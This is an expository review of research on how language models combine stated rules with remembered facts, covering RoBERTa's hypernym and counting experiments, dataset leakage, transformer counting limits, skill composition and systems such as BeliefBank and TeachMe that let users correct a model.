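RoBERTa scored 65.2% on the claims alone because it already encoded some of the answers. Adding the property statements raised the score by 23.6 points. The 1,289 test questions used new subjects and objects, so the model could not have learned the missing hypernyms during fine-tuning.

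The second row concerns meronyms, which name parts of things. For example, hands contain cells and cells contain atoms, so hands contain atoms. RoBERTa had no training on questions of this type, yet it scored 86.9% when it had to remember the first of the two facts. Talmor and colleagues suggest that it learned some of this skill in pre-training. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught it to find the statement whose subject is related to the claim's subject and copy that statement's answer. This procedure is broader than the rule about classes and works for parts too.

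The model trained on RuleTaker and Twenty Questions gained 13.7 points from the property statements, although its training included no questions with a missing hypernym. RuleTaker alone would have taught it to treat missing facts as false. Twenty Questions, which gives no supporting statements, presumably counteracted this. Training on the exact task still gave almost ten points more.

ESIM is an older, smaller type of network designed to compare two pieces of text. Its only pre-training was GloVe, a set of word vectors that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. ESIM was poor at following a stated chain, with 79.8% accuracy when the input contained everything it needed. But it still scored 76.1% without the hypernyms, 14.8 points above its baseline.

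ESIM could have made this gain through word association. If the vector for "whale" is closer to "mammal" than to the competing class, the network can choose the statement about mammals without representing the fact that whales are mammals. The program chose the competing class at random, so that class must often have been easy to reject. Some of RoBERTa's gain may also have come from word association. ESIM's 14.8-point gain doesn't measure how much, because the two networks differ in size and design as well as pre-training.

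One reviewer asked for a cleaner comparison with a randomly initialized RoBERTa. Talmor and colleagues replied that their dataset was too small to train a model that large from scratch.

### Does the model fail because it lacks a fact?

An accuracy of 88.8% doesn't show whether the errors come from missing knowledge or from bad reasoning. To find out, Talmor and colleagues asked the same model to classify each of the two hypernym facts behind every test question as true or false on its own, such as "a whale is a mammal" and "a whale is a fish". They called its answers "implicit beliefs" and sorted the test questions by whether these were correct.

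| Implicit beliefs | Accuracy on hypernym questions | Accuracy with invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.7 | 95.0 |
| Some wrong | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| All wrong | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| Overall | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| Overall, after stating the facts the model had wrong | 98.3 | 94.1 |

When both beliefs were correct, RoBERTa was as accurate as when the input stated the hypernyms. When both were wrong, it scored 13.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This low score is evidence of reasoning, because a model that classifies a whale as a fish and is told that fish have no belly button should infer, incorrectly, that a whale has none.

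They then added the correct hypernym statement to the input wherever the model's belief was wrong, which was the case for 17% of beliefs. Overall accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%.

The paper does not give the size of the three groups, but a reconstruction from its other figures is possible. Assume that each question depends on two beliefs and that each belief is wrong with probability 0.17, independently of the other. The groups then have these sizes:

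- Both beliefs correct: 0.83² ≈ 69% of questions
- One wrong: 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 28%
- Both wrong: 0.17² ≈ 3%

Weighting the three accuracies by these shares gives 0.69 × 99.7 + 0.28 × 70.0 + 0.03 × 13.0, or 88.8% using the unrounded shares. This matches the overall accuracy that Talmor and colleagues report. On this reconstruction, about three quarters of all errors come from questions with one wrong belief. Only about 2% come from questions with two correct beliefs, although these make up more than two thirds of the test.

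So RoBERTa seems to have failed mainly because it lacked facts. The rise to 98.3% is less impressive than it looks, because adding a hypernym means every fact is stated, and RoBERTa already answered nearly all such questions correctly. The more informative result is that the other 83% of beliefs didn't need an added hypernym, so the method could identify in advance the questions RoBERTa was likely to get wrong.

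The method can't show what a belief consists of. A model that accepts "A whale is a mammal" because the two words are closely associated would produce the same table. The method also requires knowing which facts a question needs, so that the model can be asked about each one. Those facts are much harder to identify outside a constructed dataset. *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024) describes eliciting a model's stored knowledge and determining where that knowledge ends as persistent problems.

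The result also depends on the choice of facts. These models are comparatively accurate about class membership. In *COMPS* (2022), which tests pre-trained models on the properties of everyday things, accuracy was 71% for taxonomic properties such as "is a mammal" and between 43% and 57% for the other kinds, such as an object's appearance or use. A model would therefore give more wrong answers about these other properties even if it reasoned about them equally well.

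### Properties that nobody has heard of

RoBERTa's training text may have included the fact that whales have belly buttons, in which case the model does not need the rule about mammals. To exclude this possibility, Talmor and colleagues built a second dataset with invented properties. One example is the claim "Toucan is a group-1." The input states that anything that has a wing or is bigger than a horse is a group-1, and that anything that is a material or has a carapace is not. To answer correctly, the model has to remember that toucans have wings and that the other three conditions don't apply to them.

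The category "group-1" was invented for the experiment, so the model could not have learned from earlier text whether a toucan belongs to it. A RoBERTa trained on such questions scored 52.3%, close to guessing, when given only the claim. It scored 99.0% when the input stated all the facts about toucans and 76.9% when the input omitted them (the paper's supplement gives 79.2% for what appears to be the same test). Stating the facts that the model had wrong raised the score from 76.9% to 94.1%.

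Overall accuracy is lower than for the whale questions partly because the model has more to remember. Each example has one true condition and three to five false ones, and a fifth of the model's beliefs were wrong. If errors are independent, the model's beliefs about an example with five conditions are all correct only about a third of the time.

This control makes the 2020 result considerably stronger, since the model cannot have already known the answers. But a model could still choose the rule about wings because the words "toucan" and "wing" are associated.

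Researchers now run similar controls on much larger models. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs reasoning tasks about real things with versions that have the same structure but fictitious content. When models failed a fictitious version, they rarely gave the correct answer to the real one, so few of these failures came from recalling a stored answer instead of reasoning. Familiar content still affected their performance in less direct ways.

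### The reviewers' objections, and flaws in the data

The NeurIPS reviewers of Talmor and colleagues' paper objected, among other things, that the baseline in the hypernym experiment might be too low. RoBERTa had seen few claims without supporting statements during training, and may have done badly on them because they were unfamiliar. Talmor and colleagues trained another model on claims alone, and it scored 69.7% instead of 65.2%. This reduces the gain from the property statements to 19.1 points, which is still large.

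Two other objections were that the sentences came from templates and that no question needed more than two hops. Talmor and colleagues replied that templates let them control what the model saw, and that they had tested natural wording on a separate set of hand-written questions. They had chosen to study how the model combined the two kinds of knowledge, leaving longer chains to RuleTaker. These choices are reasonable for a first experiment, but they mean that the 88.8% applies only to short chains in very regular English.

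The most serious objection was that a distractor might leak the answer. Each input contains a random statement about the subject of the claim, such as "A whale eats fish". The reviewer suggested that a model could combine this with the statement about mammals, without using the remembered fact that a whale is a mammal. Talmor and colleagues replied that leakage was impossible because the subjects and objects in the test set do not occur in the training set. That rules out answers memorised during fine-tuning, but not the kind of hint within a single question that the reviewer had described.

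A control in the paper's supplement partly addresses this. Talmor and colleagues replaced the subject of each claim with a meaningless word such as "foo" or "qux", and RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 55.6%, so the model could get few answers from the rest of the input alone. But the change also disconnected the claim from the statement about whales, so the model could no longer use any hint in that statement.

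Three years later, Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Language Barrier*, trained a model on the dataset's supporting statements alone, without showing it the claim. The model should have done no better than chance, but it scored 94.6% when the statements included the hypernyms and 69.0% when they did not.

The first figure is easy to explain. If the input includes the statements that a whale is a mammal, that a mammal has a belly button and that a fish does not, a reader can guess the question. Every claim the model must judge is affirmative, so the answer is "true" if the whale's class has the property and "false" if it doesn't. The 69.0% may have a similar cause. The random statement about whales indicates that the question is about whales, and the other sentences keep mentioning belly buttons. The model may make the intended inference from what it remembers about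 whales, but only after guessing the question from these clues. It may also have found some other regularity.

Foroutan and colleagues repaired the dataset by negating half of the claims and reversing their answers, so that the supporting statements alone no longer predict the answer. They then replaced the subject of each claim with a random entity and compared the model's answers with the original ones. With the hypernyms in the input, 83.1% still matched, so the model's answers largely didn't depend on the subject. The near-perfect scores with every fact stated are therefore much weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning. Without the hypernyms, the match fell to 51.5%, which shows that the answers did depend on the subject in that setting.

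The result for implicit knowledge held after the questions were repaired. Multilingual BERT, a smaller model than the RoBERTa of 2020, scored 81.2% on the repaired English questions without the hypernyms. Its accuracy ranged from 66.4% in Farsi to 84.1% in Chinese, although the translations came from Google Translate and may differ in quality. Accuracy for Farsi rose to 75.0% when the supporting statements were in English and only the claim was in Farsi. Foroutan and colleagues infer that a model can access its stored facts more easily in some languages than others.

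### Class membership or resemblance?

ESIM's score raised the possibility that a model extends a property to whatever resembles the thing in the rule. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested this in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, using invented properties. For example, they told models that dogs are "daxable" and asked whether corgis are too. As in the toucan example, the model is given the rule but has to remember that corgis are dogs.

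Their test contained 2,016 pairs in which the second item belongs to the class and 2,016 in which it does not. They chose half of the non-members for their close resemblance to the class. On a scale derived from human judgements, a bee is more similar to the category "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A model that relied only on resemblance would be more likely to attribute a new property of birds to bees than to penguins.

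Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered between 79% and 90% of the questions correctly, where chance is 50%. On average, they tended to say yes for members of the class even when similarity was low, and seldom said yes for non-members even when it was high. But the probability of a "yes" also correlated with the human-derived similarity score, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.68. People show the same tendency, extending a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins.

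Rodriguez and colleagues also searched for where the models represent class membership. They copied part of the network's activity from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. It did in 80–85% of cases with a balanced mix of questions, but in only 63–67% when they tested only questions where class and resemblance imply opposite answers. The method found no separate store of class facts that was unaffected by resemblance.

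An experiment on pre-training suggests why the two are so hard to separate. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a family tree, in which entities on the same branch share properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The sentences gave each entity's properties one by one, and the models had to infer the tree from them.

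When the models then learned a new property of one entity, they became more likely to attribute it to that entity's nearest relative than to more distant ones. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the internal representations of the eight entities clustered into exactly the intended tree. The models also applied the tree to new properties that appeared only in the prompt. A model that learns classes this way does so from shared properties, so its internal representations of a class's members will usually be similar too.

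Larger models extended properties along the tree less strongly than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a large model can memorise each fact separately and so has less need for the categories. Making a model larger may therefore improve recall without improving this kind of inference.

### Premises that current models leave out

Tests on recent models confirm that the remembered half of the task is harder. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) asked open models questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" without letting them write out any steps. When the prompt stated both facts, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-hop question correctly, even with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains in the prompt. When the models had to remember both facts, they answered 37–64% correctly, although they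 could recall each fact separately. The whale question falls between these two cases because one fact is stated and the other must be remembered.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested the mixed case with causes and effects. They told a model that heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, then asked whether heavy rain improves Timmy's health. The model has to supply the fact that vegetables are healthy. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered correctly 60–75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90%. As in 2020, a model that had the necessary knowledge needed training to use it. The unlikely premise that rain makes a child eat vegetables may also have lowered the models' accuracy.

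In these tests, the stated rule hints at which fact the model has to remember. A rule about mammals, for example, strongly suggests that it matters whether a whale is a mammal. Everyday questions often contain no such hint. In February 2026, many people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, overlooking the premise that the car has to be at the car wash.

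For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 requests that cannot work because of an unstated premise, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, while eight models did so in less than 30%. Models failed more often when the requests contained more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had made a model fail, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in normal use.

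The failures differ from those of 2020, which came mostly from facts that RoBERTa had wrong. Wu and colleagues retested four models by asking directly about the premise, without the surrounding task. The models gave a sound answer in more than 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. However, they retested only cases in which the model had originally mentioned the problem and carried on regardless, so it was bound to have the knowledge. It is unclear how many of the other failures have the same cause.

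A model can also answer correctly without using the hidden premise. It may recommend driving to the car wash only because it recommends driving everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two, so that the hidden premise applies in only one. For example, a person can't carry a couch home but can carry a lamp. A model that always gives the same kind of answer gets half the questions wrong. The whale and the salmon in the 2020 dataset serve the same purpose.

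| | Takes the precaution when the premise applies | Takes the precaution when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models in the study took unnecessary precautions more often than they missed a premise that applied. The premise they missed most often was the type in the original question, that an object has to be present at the destination. For that type, they took the right precaution only 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for other types. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions as well as the human raters did. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because their judgements had also decided which questions to include.

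Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop as the distance changed. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations, although the car wash shifted it towards driving. Distance would have made no difference to the car wash answers if the models had treated the need for the car as a condition. One of the seven recommended driving, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. The need for the car was one influence among several on these models' answers, which falls short of systematic reasoning.

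The two studies got different results on whether instructions help. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible made it avoid many more traps. But they tested this only on requests that contain a trap, so a model that simply became more likely to treat any request as a trap would also have improved. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models and scored both versions of each question. Only one of the twelve combinations made a model reliably better at telling the versions apart, by about four percentage points.

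Stating the premise outright helped more, but mainly for models that tended to miss it. It improved Llama 4 Scout's answers by 16 points and those of the stronger models by at most 7. Similarly, in the 2020 result, adding a hypernym helped on questions where RoBERTa had the fact wrong. A program can also supply the premise. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses DeepSeek V3.2 to write out the missing premises of enthymemes (arguments that leave a premise unsaid) in one to three steps. It then translates the whole argument into logical formulas so that software can check whether the conclusion follows.

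## Can a model count over facts and combine skills taught separately?

The whale question depends on one remembered fact, but a question about a band's members may depend on several. Talmor and colleagues trained RoBERTa on such questions to test counting. It learned to check a few statements against a stated total almost without error, but the statements helped much less when it had to remember some of the members itself. They also found that RoBERTa could combine skills from separate datasets. In later experiments, counting failed at larger numbers, and models often could not combine separately taught skills.

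### Counting the Beatles

Each question is about something for which Wikidata lists K facts of one kind, such as the members of a band or the children of a person. K ranges from one to four. The input contains a quantity fact ("The Beatles has four members") and k of the K member facts, such as "Ringo Starr is a member of The Beatles". The model then judges whether another person is a member.

If the input names Ringo Starr, Paul McCartney and George Harrison, one Beatle is still unnamed. The claim may be about John Lennon, who was a Beatle, or Mick Jagger, who was not, and the model must use its memory to tell them apart. Once the input names all four members, the number named (k) equals the total (K), and the model can reject any further candidate without outside knowledge. In about a quarter of the examples, k equaled K.

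The input also contains distractors, such as a quantity fact and a member fact about The Carpenters. Without them, RoBERTa learned to count sentences regardless of who they were about.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. When some members are missing from the input, half the claims are true.

| What RoBERTa sees | Some members missing | All members stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 64.1 | – |
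| Member facts and quantity fact | 73.0 | 99.7 |
| Member facts without the quantity fact | 64.4 | – |

### Was RoBERTa counting?

The 99.7% proves little by itself, because the correct answer is "false" whenever the input states all the members. ESIM, the smaller network that Talmor and colleagues used for comparison, answered "false" to almost every question, which would score about the same on this subset. RoBERTa did not do that, since it must have answered "true" to at least 46% of the true claims to reach 73% on the other questions.

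A NeurIPS reviewer of Talmor and colleagues' paper suggested a better test, listing Barack Obama as the fourth Beatle and then asking about John Lennon. Talmor and colleagues ran such tests, making some of the K member facts false, and RoBERTa still answered "false" every time. Its answer therefore depended on how many members the input listed, not on who they were. This is reasonable if a user's statements are always true, but it also means that RoBERTa did not use any implicit knowledge about Obama.

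These results don't show that RoBERTa had a general method of counting, and Talmor and colleagues wrote that their models "simulate" counting. With totals this small, RoBERTa could have learned a separate pattern for each number word, such as "four" together with four statements about the same band. Similarly, people recognise one to three objects at a glance and go step by step only for larger numbers, as *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out.

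### When RoBERTa has to remember some of the members

The supporting statements raised accuracy by only 8.9 points when some members were missing, compared with 23.6 points in the experiment on classes and properties. One reason is that many of the facts were obscure, and RoBERTa may never have stored them.

When Talmor and colleagues removed the quantity fact, accuracy fell back to 64.4%, and they concluded that RoBERTa used the total. But they removed the fact only from the test questions, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar format. To avoid this problem, the reviewer who had proposed the test wanted them to retrain the model without quantity facts as well.

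RoBERTa could also benefit from the total without adding remembered members to stated ones. About three in eight claims in the dataset are true, but half are true when a place is still open. A model that detects an open place can therefore accept claims more readily and judge each candidate from memory, without working out who the other missing members are.

Talmor and colleagues also varied which members they stated. They measured RoBERTa's confidence in each member fact on its own, then stated either the least or the most certain facts first. Results were better with the least certain facts first, by 5.5 points when the input stated a quarter of the members and by 2.7 points when it stated three quarters. Their explanation is that a statement helps most when it supplies a fact the model lacks. If RoBERTa has high confidence in Lennon and McCartney but not in Harrison and Starr, stating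 the last two completes the line-up.

However, there is a simpler explanation. A true claim is always about a member the input has not named, so stating the least certain facts leaves the best-known members for the questions. This makes the true claims easier to recognise. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

### Mixing skills in one question

To test whether skills combine, Talmor and colleagues wrote 185 questions by hand, many of which need two or more skills. For example, a question might require the model to know what class something belongs to and to compare two ages. They trained RoBERTa on mixtures of four datasets: the questions on classes (hypernyms), the counting questions, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions.

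| Training data | All 185 questions | Hypernyms and counting together |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | 62.7% | 28% |
| Counting | 66.5% | 60% |
| RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 69.2% | 68% |
| Hypernyms, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 73.5% | 48% |
| Counting, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 70.8% | 88% |
| All four | 85.4% | 84% |

Talmor and colleagues highlight the 88%, but the model that achieved it was not trained on the hypernym questions. The 84% from the model trained on all four datasets is more relevant to whether separately taught skills combine.

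The difference between 88% and 84% is probably a single question. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the subsets, but its percentages are enough to estimate them. All six scores in the last column are multiples of 4%, which fits a subset of 25 questions, so 88% is 22 correct answers and 84% is 21. By the same method, about 22 questions combine hypernyms with sizes, and about 23 combine them with ages or years. The model trained on all four datasets scored 81.8% on the first group (18 correct answers) and 73.9% on the second (17).

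With only 25 questions, a score of 84% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 65% to 94%. One reviewer called the evidence for combining skills very weak and asked for results from several training runs. The overall score is more reliable because the model trained on all four datasets answered 22 more of the 185 questions correctly than the next best. Talmor and colleagues had chosen questions that RoBERTa got wrong from the claim alone, so the fair comparison for 85.4% is the 50% expected from guessing, not the 34.6% this model scored without the supporting statements.

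In one set of questions generated from templates, the input states that physical entities are made of matter, that matter contains quarks, and that energy and abstract entities do not contain them. To decide whether a frog or a radio wave contains quarks, the model has to recall what kind of thing it is and then apply two of the stated rules. Pairing four particles with eight entities gives 32 such claims, and the reported accuracy of 96.9% corresponds to 31 correct answers.

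### Why counting is hard for a transformer

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* explains that a transformer cannot count a long row of objects one at a time without writing anything down, because each step uses up a layer. It can still count by processing all the items at once. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analysed two ways of doing this.

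In the first, the network keeps a tally for every type of token. Suppose each token is a list of *d* numbers and the vocabulary has *m* tokens. If *d* is at least *m*, each token can have its own place in the list. In the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", an attention step that weights all nine tokens equally produces 4/9 in the place for "a", 2/9 for "b", 2/9 for "c" and 1/9 for "d". Multiplying by the length gives the exact counts. If *m* is larger than *d*, tokens have to share places, so each "b" also adds a little to the tally for "a". Once *m* is at least twice *d*, the error on some sequences of length *n* grows at least as fast as √*n*.

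In the second method, the network attends only to copies of the token it has to count. If there are *c* copies, each receives a weight of 1/*c*, and the feed-forward step must recover *c* from this weight. This is easy for small counts, since 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart, but 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the feed-forward step must grow in proportion to the length of the text to tell such values apart.

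They also derived a limit for transformers with any number of layers. With many tokens and short lists, at least two tokens must have very similar lists. Suppose these are "cat" and "dog". A text with *N* copies of "cat" followed by "cat" and a text with *N* copies of "dog" followed by "cat" then look almost the same to the network, although the correct counts of "cat" differ by *N*. On at least one of the two texts, the error is at least

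*N*/2 − *AR*/(*m*^(1/*d*) − 1)

where *A* limits how much the network can amplify a small difference between inputs and *R* is the maximum size of a token's list, treated as a vector. To count accurately, the network needs a large *A*, which requires large parameters that are hard to learn.

The formula constrains large models only weakly. With lists of 4,096 numbers and 100,000 tokens, it gives no minimum error for *N* below about 700 even if *AR* is only 1, and real networks can amplify differences far more than that. It therefore does not explain why a model would fail at 50 items.

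Yehudai and colleagues' experiments suggest that training is a bigger obstacle to counting than size. They trained small transformers to count over lists of 16 to 64 numbers, and the models' errors approached those of guessing as the vocabulary grew well beyond the length of the list. Extra layers delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed as soon as the sequences became longer. Among pre-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which were trained heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic data, counted much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

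### The role of tokens

Language models are known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". They read tokens, not letters, so the way the word is divided strongly affects the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also miscount whole words. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked seven chat models for the length of lists like "[the, quick, brown, fox]". They often got it wrong, and different models made different kinds of mistakes. Some tended to give an even number when the correct one was odd, but no single adjustment to their late layers corrected this in all of them.

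In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), models' accuracy at counting the items in a list depended on what the items were, which would not happen if the models used a general counting procedure. Still, some recent models count short lists accurately. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion.

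### How far current models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many items 205 models could count. They showed each model a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were, starting with one and adding one each time. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it gets most answers wrong. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually stayed near 100% up to a model's capacity and then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths.

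| Model | Capacity with reasoning off | Capacity with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 38 |

Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20–30%, so small differences in the table mean little. Newer models are not always better, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. The median rose only from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text models accept grew about eightyfold.

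The choice of symbols also affects how high a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§). The number of tokens per item explained about 1% of such variation within a model, which is further evidence that tokenization is not the main cause.

Across 77 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, reasoning before the answer made no difference to the median capacity, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with it on. Dai and Fan think this is because a written note helps only if the model can find its place again. After writing "37 so far", a model cannot tell which letter in a row of identical letters was the 37th. Dai and Fan did not let the models use tools, and a one-line program would have solved every question.

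Written steps help much more when the items differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 records about different cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 models or pairs of related models to count them. When the models answered immediately, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, though accuracy still fell when many records were spread through a long passage.

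Shan and colleagues looked inside two of the models to find out why. When Qwen3-8B answers immediately, it attends to many records at once and forms only a rough estimate of their number. When it reasons first, it lists the records one by one, attending mainly to the next record each time. Shan and colleagues then erased the model's internal representation of the original records after it had written the list, and accuracy stayed at 97%. Erasing the representation of the list instead reduced accuracy to 1%, so the model was counting from its own short list rather than from the long passage.

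The members of a band have different names, so the Beatles task is closer to Shan and colleagues' records than to Dai and Fan's identical letters. A current model could write the names down and count them, but it would still have to recall any names the user left out.

### Do separately taught skills combine?

Newer experiments on this question use far more data than the 185 questions of 2020. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) directly studied how a model combines remembered facts with stated ones. They created biographies of fictional people and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to memorise some of them, while other facts appeared only in the input. A typical question is what occupation the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor has. The input names the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is and what they do. The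 model writes out its steps before it answers.

One version of the model learned to answer some questions from memory and others from the input, but its training included no questions that need both. Another version trained only on these combined questions. The table gives both versions' accuracy on new combined questions.

| Training | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
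|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Models trained on just one skill correctly answered at least 94% of familiar questions of that type, but the separate skills did not combine well. Direct training worked much better on familiar relations but did not carry over to new ones. The best method was to teach the two skills separately and then use reinforcement learning on combined questions, which nearly doubled accuracy in all three columns. Models that had first learned only one skill generalised poorly after the same reinforcement learning.

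Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created a new ability here, because the model still did better than its earlier version when both had 512 attempts at each question. They tested only small models, with up to 3 billion parameters.

RoBERTa's apparent success in 2020 came partly from the easier format. It only had to choose between true and false, whereas the Qwen model had to name the right person, job or other fact after a chain of two to five steps.

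He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar gap in tasks that state everything the model needs. They asked models to update lists and other data structures. A single-skill task might be to insert one number into a list, and a combined task might be to insert, delete and insert again. Reinforcement learning on single operations brought little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on mixed sequences improved performance on both kinds of task. The hardest problems required merging results from several branches. On these, the model trained on single operations performed each operation almost perfectly, but its performance on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero.

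He and colleagues give two reasons: errors build up over a sequence, and a model that practises single steps rarely meets the intermediate states that earlier steps produce. Their models could already perform many single operations before the experiment began, so the results need not contradict Cheng and colleagues' advice to teach single skills first. In both studies, models needed the individual skills and then practice in combining them.

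The practice may not need to be as complex as the final task. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left one way of passing on intermediate results out of a model's reinforcement learning, and the model became worse at chains of three and four steps that required it. Restoring short examples repaired more of the damage than restoring longer ones. RuleTaker's puzzles may have given RoBERTa similar practice in 2020, since they require a model to combine several statements. Adding RuleTaker and Twenty Questions to the counting data raised the number of correct answers from 15 to 22 on about 25 questions that involved both hypernyms and counting.

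## Can a user correct a model by telling it one fact?

Talmor and colleagues hoped that users could correct a model's mistakes by talking to it. If a model denies that whales have belly buttons, telling it that mammals have them should correct that answer and similar ones about dolphins and dogs, without retraining. Later systems partly achieved this. Current models usually accept a user's correction, but they also accept many false ones.

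For a user's correction to work, a program has to store it, find it again when a related question comes up and add it to the input. The model then has to follow the correction even when it contradicts what it learned in training. RoBERTa largely did so when the input stated class facts it had wrong, but Talmor and colleagues did not test storing and retrieving corrections.

### Repairing contradictions among a model's answers

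A correction is more useful if it also changes related answers, but language models often give contradictory answers. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, quote a system that called oxygen colourless, then blue, and then said the gas that plants produce is green. They built a memory, also called BeliefBank, that stores a model's answers, which they call beliefs, and changes some of those that clash.

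Kassner and colleagues used Macaw, a version of T5 trained to answer questions. It answers questions such as "Is a poodle a dog?" with yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1. They added 2,612 weighted constraints from ConceptNet and WordNet, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A standard constraint solver then looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing one of Macaw's answers is Macaw's confidence in that answer, and the penalty for breaking a constraint is the constraint's weight.

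For example, Macaw said that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose also that the rule "trees are plants" has a weight of 0.8 and the rule "nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate" has a weight of 1.0. The solver's main options are these:

| Answers changed | Cost of the changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
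| A pine is not a vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A pine is not a plant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| A pine is neither a plant nor a tree | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver picks the cheapest option and drops the claim that a pine is a vertebrate.

BeliefBank also feeds earlier answers back to the model. Before each new question, the system adds three stored beliefs to the input, preferably ones that a wrong answer would contradict. Macaw first answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the input included the belief that a swallow is not a fish.

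Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Macaw answered "yes" to about 98% of the true statements, but also to so many false ones that only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. For example, it answered "yes" to the statement that a poodle is a bathroom. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 69.3. The solver raised the score to 85.8, and the solver and reminders together raised it to 86.6. With the solver alone, the answers satisfied 96.0% of the applicable constraints, up from 72.5%. The test favoured the solver, however, because Kassner and colleagues had used the same constraints to work out many of the correct answers.

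In a brief trial, a person corrected every wrong belief after the first tenth of the questions, about six on average. The final F1 score and consistency each rose by two points more than the corrected beliefs alone accounted for, so the corrections spread a little to other beliefs. Errors can spread in the same way. Macaw's answer that a rat is not a cat was correct, but the solver reversed it because several weak rules, based on rats having tails and catching mice, outweighed a strong one.

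### Storing what the user says

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that stores the user's corrections. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters writes a short argument for each possible answer to a question. The same model then judges whether each premise is true and discards the argument if it rejects one. The user sees the best remaining argument and can point out a false or missing premise.

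In one dialogue, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe repeats its wrong answer, this time giving the reason that magnets attract copper, and the user has to correct that too. TeachMe stores both corrections in its memory. When the user later asks about a copper pan, a search program finds up to five stored sentences that share words with the question and adds them to the input. TeachMe also tries arguments that start from each of these sentences.

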